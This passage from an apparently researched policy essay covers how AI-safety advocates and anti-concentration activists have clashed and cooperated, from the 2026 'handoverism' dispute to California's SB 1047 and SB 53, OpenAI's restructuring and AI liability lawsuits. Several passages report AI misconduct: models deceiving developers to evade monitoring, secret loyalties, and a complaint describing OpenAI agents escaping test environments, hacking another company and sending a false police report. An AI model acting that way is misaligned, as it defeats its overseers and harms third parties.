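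The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all the chips in one project might give the United States a bigger lead, and with it more time to pause at a dangerous moment. It might equally frighten China into merging its own projects, and a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China would have trouble stopping. The effect on the risk of theft is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer sites to protect and more money for security, but it would attract more determined thieves.

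Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitor with the expertise to notice wrongdoing, and no commercial reason to sell its best systems. It could more easily keep powerful models to itself or build a secret loyalty into them, and it would be closely tied to one government. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging would do more harm than good, and tells anyone very confident of the opposite that "you shouldn't be."

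Their reasoning is a stronger argument against a single project than for thirty. Forethought suggests working on safeguards that would help in either case. A few developers under the same safety rules, with outside auditors and several independent customers, might do reasonably well against both dangers. But the safeguards would be hard to keep in place, because a project that had become powerful enough could ignore them more easily than it could ignore a competitor.

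### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In the autumn of 2026, a public dispute among AI companies involved both fears. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser, described a "silent consensus" in his industry that AI would surpass people and take increasing control of companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that the belief had spread because people thought this future inevitable, not because they thought it good. AI Now had complained about talk of inevitability a year earlier, from the opposite side of the industry. Ball published the lecture on November 18 as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

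Ruxandra Teslo, a writer who had just moved to San Francisco, described in *Handing over humanity* (2026) a conversation with someone who worked at a big AI lab. He told her calmly that once superintelligence arrived, he could see no alternative to rule by AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He did not want this outcome, but he preferred it to everyone dying. People soon called such views "handoverism".

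In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. The reasoning she reported resembles the usual case for self-driving cars, which is that once statistics show the machine is safer, refusing to use it becomes irrational, or even unethical.

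Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a February interview of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The same month, Amodei argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. Such weapons would remove the soldiers who could refuse an illegal order. In a 2024 essay, he imagined, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distributed resources. But he had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

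Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei answered within hours that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it finish particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He also accepted that some uses of AI might have to slow or stop while people adjusted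 to lost jobs, and that AI might need limits when it builds more AI. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes his charge that rivals repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

Amodei cited his earlier essays and interviews in favor of democratic oversight (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He did not address the remarks that Axios had collected (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). Axios stood by its report.

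The quarrel also involved commercial interests. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares dipped below their opening price on the day of the story. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger on the catastrophic-risk side, suspected that the phrase "top AI executives" referred mostly to OpenAI. Castro thought the companies' positions were closer than their rhetoric suggested, since Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" that same month.

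The denials settle less than they seem to. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is reasonable for any one task, but *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when companies delegate millions of them. In that account, software takes over lending, hiring, research and procurement, and officials then find that they cannot do without it, though nobody voted to hand over government. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quoted, fears a similar future in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any longer.

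A deliberate handover would also raise the anti-concentration activists' question, since somebody would have to decide on it. If a company's staff made that choice, they would exercise enormous power over everyone else, however benevolent the system they chose. Amodei's appeal to democratic legitimacy answers this in principle, but it leaves open how voters could reverse the decision, which catastrophic-risk advocates would want to know first.

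Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that any company has a good answer. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he accepted that Amodei's denial matched his earlier public statements, and thought Axios had been uncharitable, since people already let AI make decisions whenever they use it to write code. He also noted that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had disavowed the silent consensus. But he thought every alternative to a handover that he knew of was at least as bad, except not building superintelligence at all. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, was more suspicious, partly because of what he called much more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also cited an estimate by Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. If she is even roughly right, some people who warn about loss of control object mainly to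 losing it to the wrong AI.

OpenAI replied to the controversy on November 30 with *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also asked AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to loosen them only as safeguards improve. These two ideas are hard to combine, because companies that agree on limits to their products are competing less. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not.

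## What have they fought for together, and did they win?

While the 2023 quarrel went on, groups from both movements started working together in California and Washington. They campaigned for a state safety law, against OpenAI's plan to leave nonprofit control, and against federal attempts to override state AI laws. They won a partial victory in California by combining two separate sets of demands in one bill. In the OpenAI campaign, they defended the same legal obligation for somewhat different reasons. In the fight over federal preemption, they mainly needed to defeat the same opponent.

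### SB 1047: two wish lists in one bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. Two were safety groups, Encode Justice and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. The third was Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that campaigns to give ordinary people more economic power.

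Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024) led with CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster where researchers, start-ups and community groups could develop AI, and put safety testing second. The group's case for the bill, reproduced in California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), was that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control the cloud computing that AI developers need and also own businesses that buy it or compete with the buyers, so they can offer one start-up a better price than its rival. An early draft addressed this by requiring companies that sold computing clusters or access to the largest models to publish uniform prices, and by forbidding unlawful discrimination between customers.

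The blogger Scott Alexander, who interviewed anonymous supporters of the bill for Astral Codex Ten, wrote that Economic Security was not part of "our conspiracy", his joking name for the safety movement. He thought "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the group's demands with the movement's.

The safety half of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that killed large numbers of people or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. Outside auditors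 would check compliance every year.

The attorney general could sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fine would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In April 2024 most of SB 1047's listed supporters were safety groups and start-ups, with a few exceptions, including an ironworkers' council and the progressive group Indivisible. By September its supporters included the state labor federation, large unions of service and grocery workers, and the National Organization for Women, according to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024).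 SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, which had gone on strike the year before partly over AI, also supported it. More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainers then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). They thanked him for new laws against the digital copying of performers and asked him to sign SB 1047 too, which they called a bill "about protecting everyone".

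Dean Ball, then a critic of the bill and later the OpenAI executive who attacked the "silent consensus", thought this support for the bill was shallow. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he wrote that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it, and that they liked anything that "hurts AI". The entertainers' letter does discuss grave threats from AI, not only lost jobs. But signing a group letter is weak evidence of what someone fears most, and Ball was probably right that many signers would have backed almost any restriction on AI companies.

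### Opposition from open-source developers

Meta, OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047, along with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. Anthropic criticized an early version and, after Wiener made changes, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

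Other opponents used the anti-concentration activists' own arguments. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wrote a joint letter to Wiener with Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds them. They objected that a developer who gives away a model cannot control what others do with it (Mozilla, 2024). Holding the developer responsible would be like asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody will type a ransom note. If developers stopped publishing models to avoid this risk, small firms and universities would have to rent them from the largest companies. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) warned that the bill would leave AI more "closed and consolidated".

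Supporters of SB 1047 kept saying that only a few major firms would have to comply. Democrats on the House Science Committee replied with a version of the capture argument, that those firms could then influence the regulator to protect their own position.

Wiener's amendments addressed some of this. The bill as passed required "reasonable care" from developers, where the August draft had required "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. Its shutdown duty covered only copies of a model that the developer still controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. But a developer would still have had to consider how other people might modify its model, and could not have published a model that was too dangerous. Mozilla and the safety groups disagreed about those restrictions.

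The largest companies opposed SB 1047, which counts against the theory that it was their own scheme. The bill could still have reduced competition, since a company can dislike a rule that hurts its smaller rivals more. Astral Codex Ten tried to use stock prices to test the predictions of disaster. The day before the veto, prediction markets gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. If investors had expected serious damage, the veto should have raised AI companies' shares by about a third of that damage. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5% on average, the same as the NASDAQ index. This is decent evidence about the largest companies, but much weaker for the start-ups and volunteer developers Mozilla was worried about, most of whom have no share price.

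The Future of Life Institute supported the bill but warned the judiciary committee that if CalCompute depended on private donations, the money would probably come from the companies the bill regulated and give them influence over the cluster. The bill as passed still allowed the University of California to accept private donations for CalCompute.

### The veto, and what survived in SB 53

By the time SB 1047 reached the governor, its economic half was much weaker. Legislators had removed the pricing rules, and the state would start planning CalCompute only if the legislature set aside money for it. In a letter that appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, industry and free-market groups opposed to the bill complained that CalCompute had shrunk to "a mere feasibility study". Legislators had also weakened the safety duties, but most of them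 remained.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill regulated models by size instead of by what people did with them. A big model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, while a small, specialized one might be just as dangerous and face none. Anti-concentration activists also tend to care more about how a bank or an employer uses AI than about how large the model is. But the bill's supporters thought he was making excuses, and Astral Codex Ten pointed out that nobody in the debate had asked him to regulate small models.

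In 2025, the AI Now Institute criticized both sides of the fight over SB 1047. It repeated its complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It also considered the bill narrow, and thought the industry's furious opposition showed that the companies' earlier enthusiasm for regulation was insincere.

After the veto, Governor Newsom appointed a panel of academics to recommend legislation he could sign. Supporters of CalCompute kept campaigning, and in January 2025 a commentary in CalMatters (2025) compared it to the Postal Service, as shared infrastructure that private companies would not have provided equally to everyone. In June 2025 the panel favored disclosure, which became the core of Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Economic Security and Encode sponsored the bill with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

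The table compares an early draft of SB 1047, the version Newsom vetoed, and SB 53. The SB 53 details come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| | SB 1047, March 2024 draft | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar ability | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
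| Unsafe models | No training or release if an unreasonable risk remains | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | Company must publish its own safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Where appropriate | Every year | None required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
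| Fair-pricing rules | Yes | No | No |
| CalCompute | State plans and creates it | State plans it, if funded | Consortium designs a framework for it |

In California, safety groups won the first American state law written specifically for frontier AI. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Companies must report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The law also protects employees who report such dangers.

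But each company writes the framework it has to follow, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company in the top tier. SB 53 also doesn't make companies newly liable for harm their AI causes, as *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reassured readers. KQED's headline was *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

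Economic Security California Action got less from SB 53 than its safety partners did. In its *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), Olle thanked those partners and celebrated "the creation of a public option for computing power", but the statute only appoints people to design one. The big cloud companies kept control of the computers and stayed free to set their prices.

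Still, the group had reason to stay in the coalition, because within a few months it had gone from a lapsed proposal to an official process that it could press the state to finish and fund. Its wider program has not changed much. Economic Security California Action's *Building a Tech Economy That Works for All Californians* (2026) calls for stronger antitrust enforcement, public technology infrastructure, and a ban on surveillance pricing, in which a company uses data about a customer to decide what to charge.

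### Who should control OpenAI?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit company to raise money, but capped investors' returns and kept the nonprofit's board in charge. A charity must legally use its assets for its purpose, and a state attorney general can go to court if its directors don't. This gave OpenAI's critics an unusual opportunity to challenge the company without a new law, if the attorney general of California, where it operates, or Delaware, where it is incorporated, was willing to act.

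Public Citizen raised the issue early, first writing to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in January 2024. It soon wrote again, citing a new lawsuit by Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. Its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* argued that if the nonprofit no longer served the public, California should dissolve it and give its assets, likely worth billions of dollars, to other charities, such as foundations for AI ethics and safety.

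In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits. OpenAI's nonprofit would receive shares in the company but give up control of it. Two coalitions opposed the plan. Not For Private Gain, which former OpenAI employees helped organize, published an open letter in April 2025 signed by law professors, nonprofit leaders and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. EyesOnOpenAI brought together dozens of California foundations, labor groups and community groups.

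Both coalitions wanted the attorneys general to enforce the same charitable duty, but they emphasized different parts of it. Not For Private Gain considered control essential. It argued that a nonprofit that could overrule investors was a safeguard in case OpenAI built AI more capable than people, and that no sum of money could replace this. EyesOnOpenAI focused more on the charity's wealth, which it thought OpenAI's executives were taking from the public. These concerns could conflict. Public Citizen originally proposed selling the nonprofit's interest at full price and giving the money to independent charities, which would have protected the wealth but ended the nonprofit's control.

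OpenAI gave way in May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The final restructuring, in October 2025, gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion. It also gave the nonprofit the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also required a safety committee under the nonprofit that can stop the release of a model.

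Both groups of critics helped win this concession, which was real but less than either wanted. The old limit on investors' profits disappeared. Nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the foundation would have to supervise itself. EyesOnOpenAI had asked for the charity's money to go to an independent organization, but it stayed with OpenAI.

During the campaign, OpenAI used its legal defense against Musk to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits. These included safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute, as well as the San Francisco Foundation, a community grantmaker that had helped organize the California charities. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had previously worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door during dinner with a subpoena. He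 said OpenAI wanted Encode's private messages about SB 53.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case, and that the company was entitled to ask who was paying for it. That was a fair question for a group that had intervened in the lawsuit. Encode said it had no funding from Musk. The Future of Life Institute had taken his money in earlier years. Neither the brief nor that money explains OpenAI's interest in a California safety bill, which had nothing to do with Musk's claims. Some of OpenAI's own staff publicly criticized the subpoenas.

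Musk lost his case in 2026, when a jury decided that he had waited too long to sue. Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta again the following week. OpenAI had agreed to buy computing equipment from Cerebras, a chip company that lists Altman and Brockman among its investors, and the coalition called this self-dealing. It also asked Bonta to confirm that the structure he had accepted was strong enough to keep the executives in check.

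### Defending state laws against Washington

SB 53 and state laws on hiring software, digital copies of performers and algorithmic rent-setting would have little effect if Congress overrode them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Under the Senate's version, a state could keep its AI laws only by giving up federal broadband money.

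The industry's best argument was that fifty sets of rules are expensive to obey. In the SB 1047 debate, a coalition of trade associations had complained that "a patchwork of inconsistent AI regulations" would burden developers and confuse them about which standard to follow. For example, California's SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, gives 72 hours. A company can comply with both by using the shorter deadline, so this difference is a nuisance but manageable. The patchwork is a bigger problem when states define the same thing differently or impose conflicting requirements.

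Almost everyone who wanted any kind of AI law opposed the ban. Encode, Public Citizen, unions and child-safety groups all campaigned against it, as did forty state attorneys general from both parties and seventeen Republican governors. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She briefly agreed with Ted Cruz, the ban's main Senate sponsor, on a softer, five-year version, then backed out. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban.

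The lopsided vote makes the victory look bigger than it was. Once the compromise had collapsed and the ban was certain to lose, its supporters had no reason to vote to keep it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. If senators had voted a few days earlier on a version with exceptions for children and musicians, the result might have been close.

Within months, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the annual defense bill, and failed again in early December 2025. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some of their broadband money. The order also called for a draft federal law that would override state AI laws except on some subjects, including child safety.

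A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but can use one to threaten lawsuits and withhold money. That may deter a small state from passing a new law, but it is less likely to work on California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

The preemption fight is the allies' clearest success, but it also required the least agreement on anything else, since people who want completely different laws can all oppose Congress abolishing them. The alliance would face a harder test if Congress offered strict national rules for frontier developers in return for ending all state AI laws. Some catastrophic-risk advocates might be tempted, since they care most about a handful of companies that a federal agency could supervise. Anti-concentration activists would lose the state rules on hiring, prices and privacy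 that matter most to them, and get a regulator for a danger many of them doubt.

One provision of SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict as the state's. A national law built on that principle would be a better bargain because it would set minimum standards that states could exceed. Both movements could support it without giving up what they had won.

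## Do both want AI companies held liable?

Both movements think AI companies should pay when their systems hurt people, but California's SB 53 gives victims no new right to compensation. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute included liability among its demands. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors attacked the institute's letter, but they also wanted the law to hold companies accountable for their products' output.

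The two groups have overlapping but different reasons for wanting AI companies held liable. Anti-concentration activists mostly want a remedy for people whom companies have already hurt, and a lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records it would not otherwise disclose. Catastrophic-risk advocates mostly want the threat of a lawsuit to make companies more careful beforehand, for example when executives are deciding whether to spend another three months on testing. One lawsuit can serve both purposes if the company can afford to pay for the harm and someone survives to sue.

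### What a plaintiff has to prove

In a negligence claim, the most familiar kind, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her injury. Reasonable care is hard to establish for AI, because if nobody can explain why a model did something, it is hard to say what a careful developer would have done differently. Judges may then look at what other developers do, which protects an industry whose members are all careless in the same way. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to write a duty of care for AI firms into federal law. Their draft would also override state AI laws, which is the bargain most likely to split the alliance.

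Under strict liability, a plaintiff has to prove only that an activity caused the harm, not that the defendant was careless. Courts already apply it to a few activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A careful developer would pay as much for an accident as a careless one, which is the usual objection, but it should have fewer accidents. Developers also couldn't save money by doing just enough to look reasonable in court. The SAFE AI Act, a draft in Congress, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders.

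Product liability law makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defective design or a missing warning. Lawyers have argued for years about whether software counts as a product, and chatbot companies can also argue that a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia objected to its design, but not where she objected to the ideas it expressed.

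Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would class AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general sue in federal court. Companies could not use their terms of service to make customers give up these rights, and states could pass stronger laws. The act would apply to harm that happened before it passed if the victim sued afterwards. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists four grounds for suing, including careless design and a product that is defective and unreasonably dangerous.

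The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* lists the bill's endorsers. They include Encode, children's groups such as Fairplay, the political reform group Issue One, and the American Association for Justice, whose members are trial lawyers and would earn fees from the suits. Meetali Jain, who founded the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), a group that supports victims of technology companies, argued that product liability gives companies a reason to think about safety while they are still designing their products. Catastrophic-risk advocates make the same argument. But Encode is the only prominent safety group on the list, and most of the others back the bill out of concern about harm to children.

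Opponents of the act, such as Reason in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), think it would set back American AI and the economy. As of June 2026, AIP's bill tracker, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, listed no action on the act since its introduction. In October a House Democrat floated a separate draft to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

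Consumer-protection law has moved faster because the statutes already exist. Most states ban deceptive or unfair business practices, and an attorney general can sue on everyone's behalf without proving that a particular defect injured a particular user. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's advertising, which shows ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, with evidence that ChatGPT gets things wrong. It also alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms the health or comfort of the community, and asks that Sam Altman pay personally. The privacy group EPIC welcomed the suit in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), commenting that "No law has an AI exemption."

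Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, also under consumer-protection laws, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that similar consumer-protection claims had won $942 million from Meta. OpenAI says its protections for young users go beyond those of many competitors. Private plaintiffs have also brought dozens of suits, and the Tech Justice Law Project's docket included seven against OpenAI in spring 2026.

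The attorneys general began with concerns about suicidal teenagers, but they are now also asking judges to address AI alignment. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the eight states asked for an order against developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values. In September, Florida asked its judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion is still pending. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but it did not attribute the pause to the motion.

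Criminal law can punish executives personally as well as take money from their companies. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Ohm told the senators that existing criminal laws may not cover hacking by AI agents because they can require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human beings. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, a prosecutor may find no person who intended the break-in.

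American food law has a way around this. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and didn't. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended the violation. A similar rule for AI would make a chief executive more careful than a fine would, because shareholders pay the fine but the executive would have to serve the prison sentence. But it could also punish someone for a failure that no expert had foreseen, which is one reason courts confine the food rule mostly to minor offenses. Hawley would make AI firms liable for reckless design, which means they must have ignored a serious risk.

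### The November 2026 lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued the leading AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court to stop them from building more advanced AI. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which warns about advanced AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and its foundation, and two companies in SpaceX's AI division. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the plaintiffs' legal team, which includes a lawyer from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

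They sued under California's unfair competition law, which protects the public as well as business rivals. It forbids unlawful and unfair business practices, so a plaintiff can use it to enforce other laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build better AI
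- trying to build AGI or superintelligence
- putting advanced models into use despite a risk of catastrophe
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers
- putting models into use that could slip out of their developers' control

The hacking claim should be the easiest for a judge to accept, because hacking is already illegal and the incidents have happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens by describing how hundreds of OpenAI agents escaped their test environments in July and broke into another company's platform. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI did not notice for days, and that AI agents also got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But no American statute forbids building superintelligence, so the claims about development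 depend much more on persuading the judge that building it is a public nuisance or an unfair practice.

As evidence of the danger, the plaintiffs cite the companies' own leaders. They quote Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". In 2023, activists at DAIR called such warnings self-serving hype. Public Citizen and its partners now treat them as admissions, and wrote, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The companies' statements make it hard for them to argue in court that the danger is imaginary. Two days before the suit, for example, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that the harm from an AI catastrophe might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover.

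None of the five practices involves monopoly, lost jobs or surveillance, although Public Citizen has spent decades opposing corporate power. Lawyers choose the arguments they think will win, so a legal brief doesn't necessarily show what a group believes. Still, a well-known consumer group has put its name to the claim that AI could kill everyone, which few anti-concentration activists would have done in 2023.

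The plaintiffs want an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under this California law. Damages compensate for a loss after it happens, and a rich company can pay them and carry on. An injunction can prevent the loss, and a company that disobeys one is in contempt of court. It also works equally well against a company that could never afford to pay for the damage. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) describes the requested order as one against developing or deploying new models, so the plaintiffs want a pause, not safer versions of the same work.

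Judges are cautious about such orders. They normally want to see a real and imminent threat, and they weigh the harm that stopping would do to the defendant and the public. They also need to know what would count as obeying. "Do not break into other people's computers" is clear, but a judge would struggle to define which improvements to ChatGPT are forbidden. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published two months before the suit, lawyers doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

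The nonprofits must also show that the companies have cost them money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which gives their argument some support. Even if they win, the order would bind only the companies they sued, leaving developers in China and other American firms free to continue. By November 13, no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

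### A company can lose only what it has

If judges won't stop AI companies before they cause harm, people can still sue them afterwards. But a company that owes more than it owns goes bankrupt, and its shareholders lose only their shares, which limits how much the threat of damages can influence the company.

Suppose a company's next model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected loss, which is the harm multiplied by its probability, is $10 billion. If the company is worth $500 billion, it can't pay more than that, so its expected payment is at most 0.1% of $500 billion, or $0.5 billion. At least 95% of the expected loss falls on everyone else.

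Suppose a safety measure would cost $2 billion and halve the risk. It would be worth having, because it would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion. But it would reduce the company's expected payment by only $0.25 billion, so a company that cared only about legal bills would not buy it.

The table uses the same 0.1% chance for harms of different sizes and adds a start-up worth $50 million. It assumes victims always win, so real payments would be smaller.

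| Harm, if it happens | Expected harm | Most a $500 billion company can expect to pay | Most a $50 million start-up can expect to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $1 million | $50,000 |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million | $50,000 |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $50,000 |

Liability therefore works best on the harms that anti-concentration activists talk about most. OpenAI could pay every family that is suing it and stay in business, so it has good reason to prevent the next case. Liability works badly on the largest disasters and not at all on extinction, which would leave no plaintiffs, courts or shareholders. Executives have another reason to avoid extinction, since they would die too. But catastrophic-risk advocates worry more that executives underestimate the probability of a disaster than that they want one, and liability can't correct that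 estimate if nobody would be left to sue.

Liability also has limits for anti-concentration activists, because courts compensate particular people for particular kinds of injury. A company that replaces half a city's workforce, or grows so large that its rivals give up, may not have committed any wrong that these claims cover. Activists need antitrust law to make companies smaller and labor law to protect jobs.

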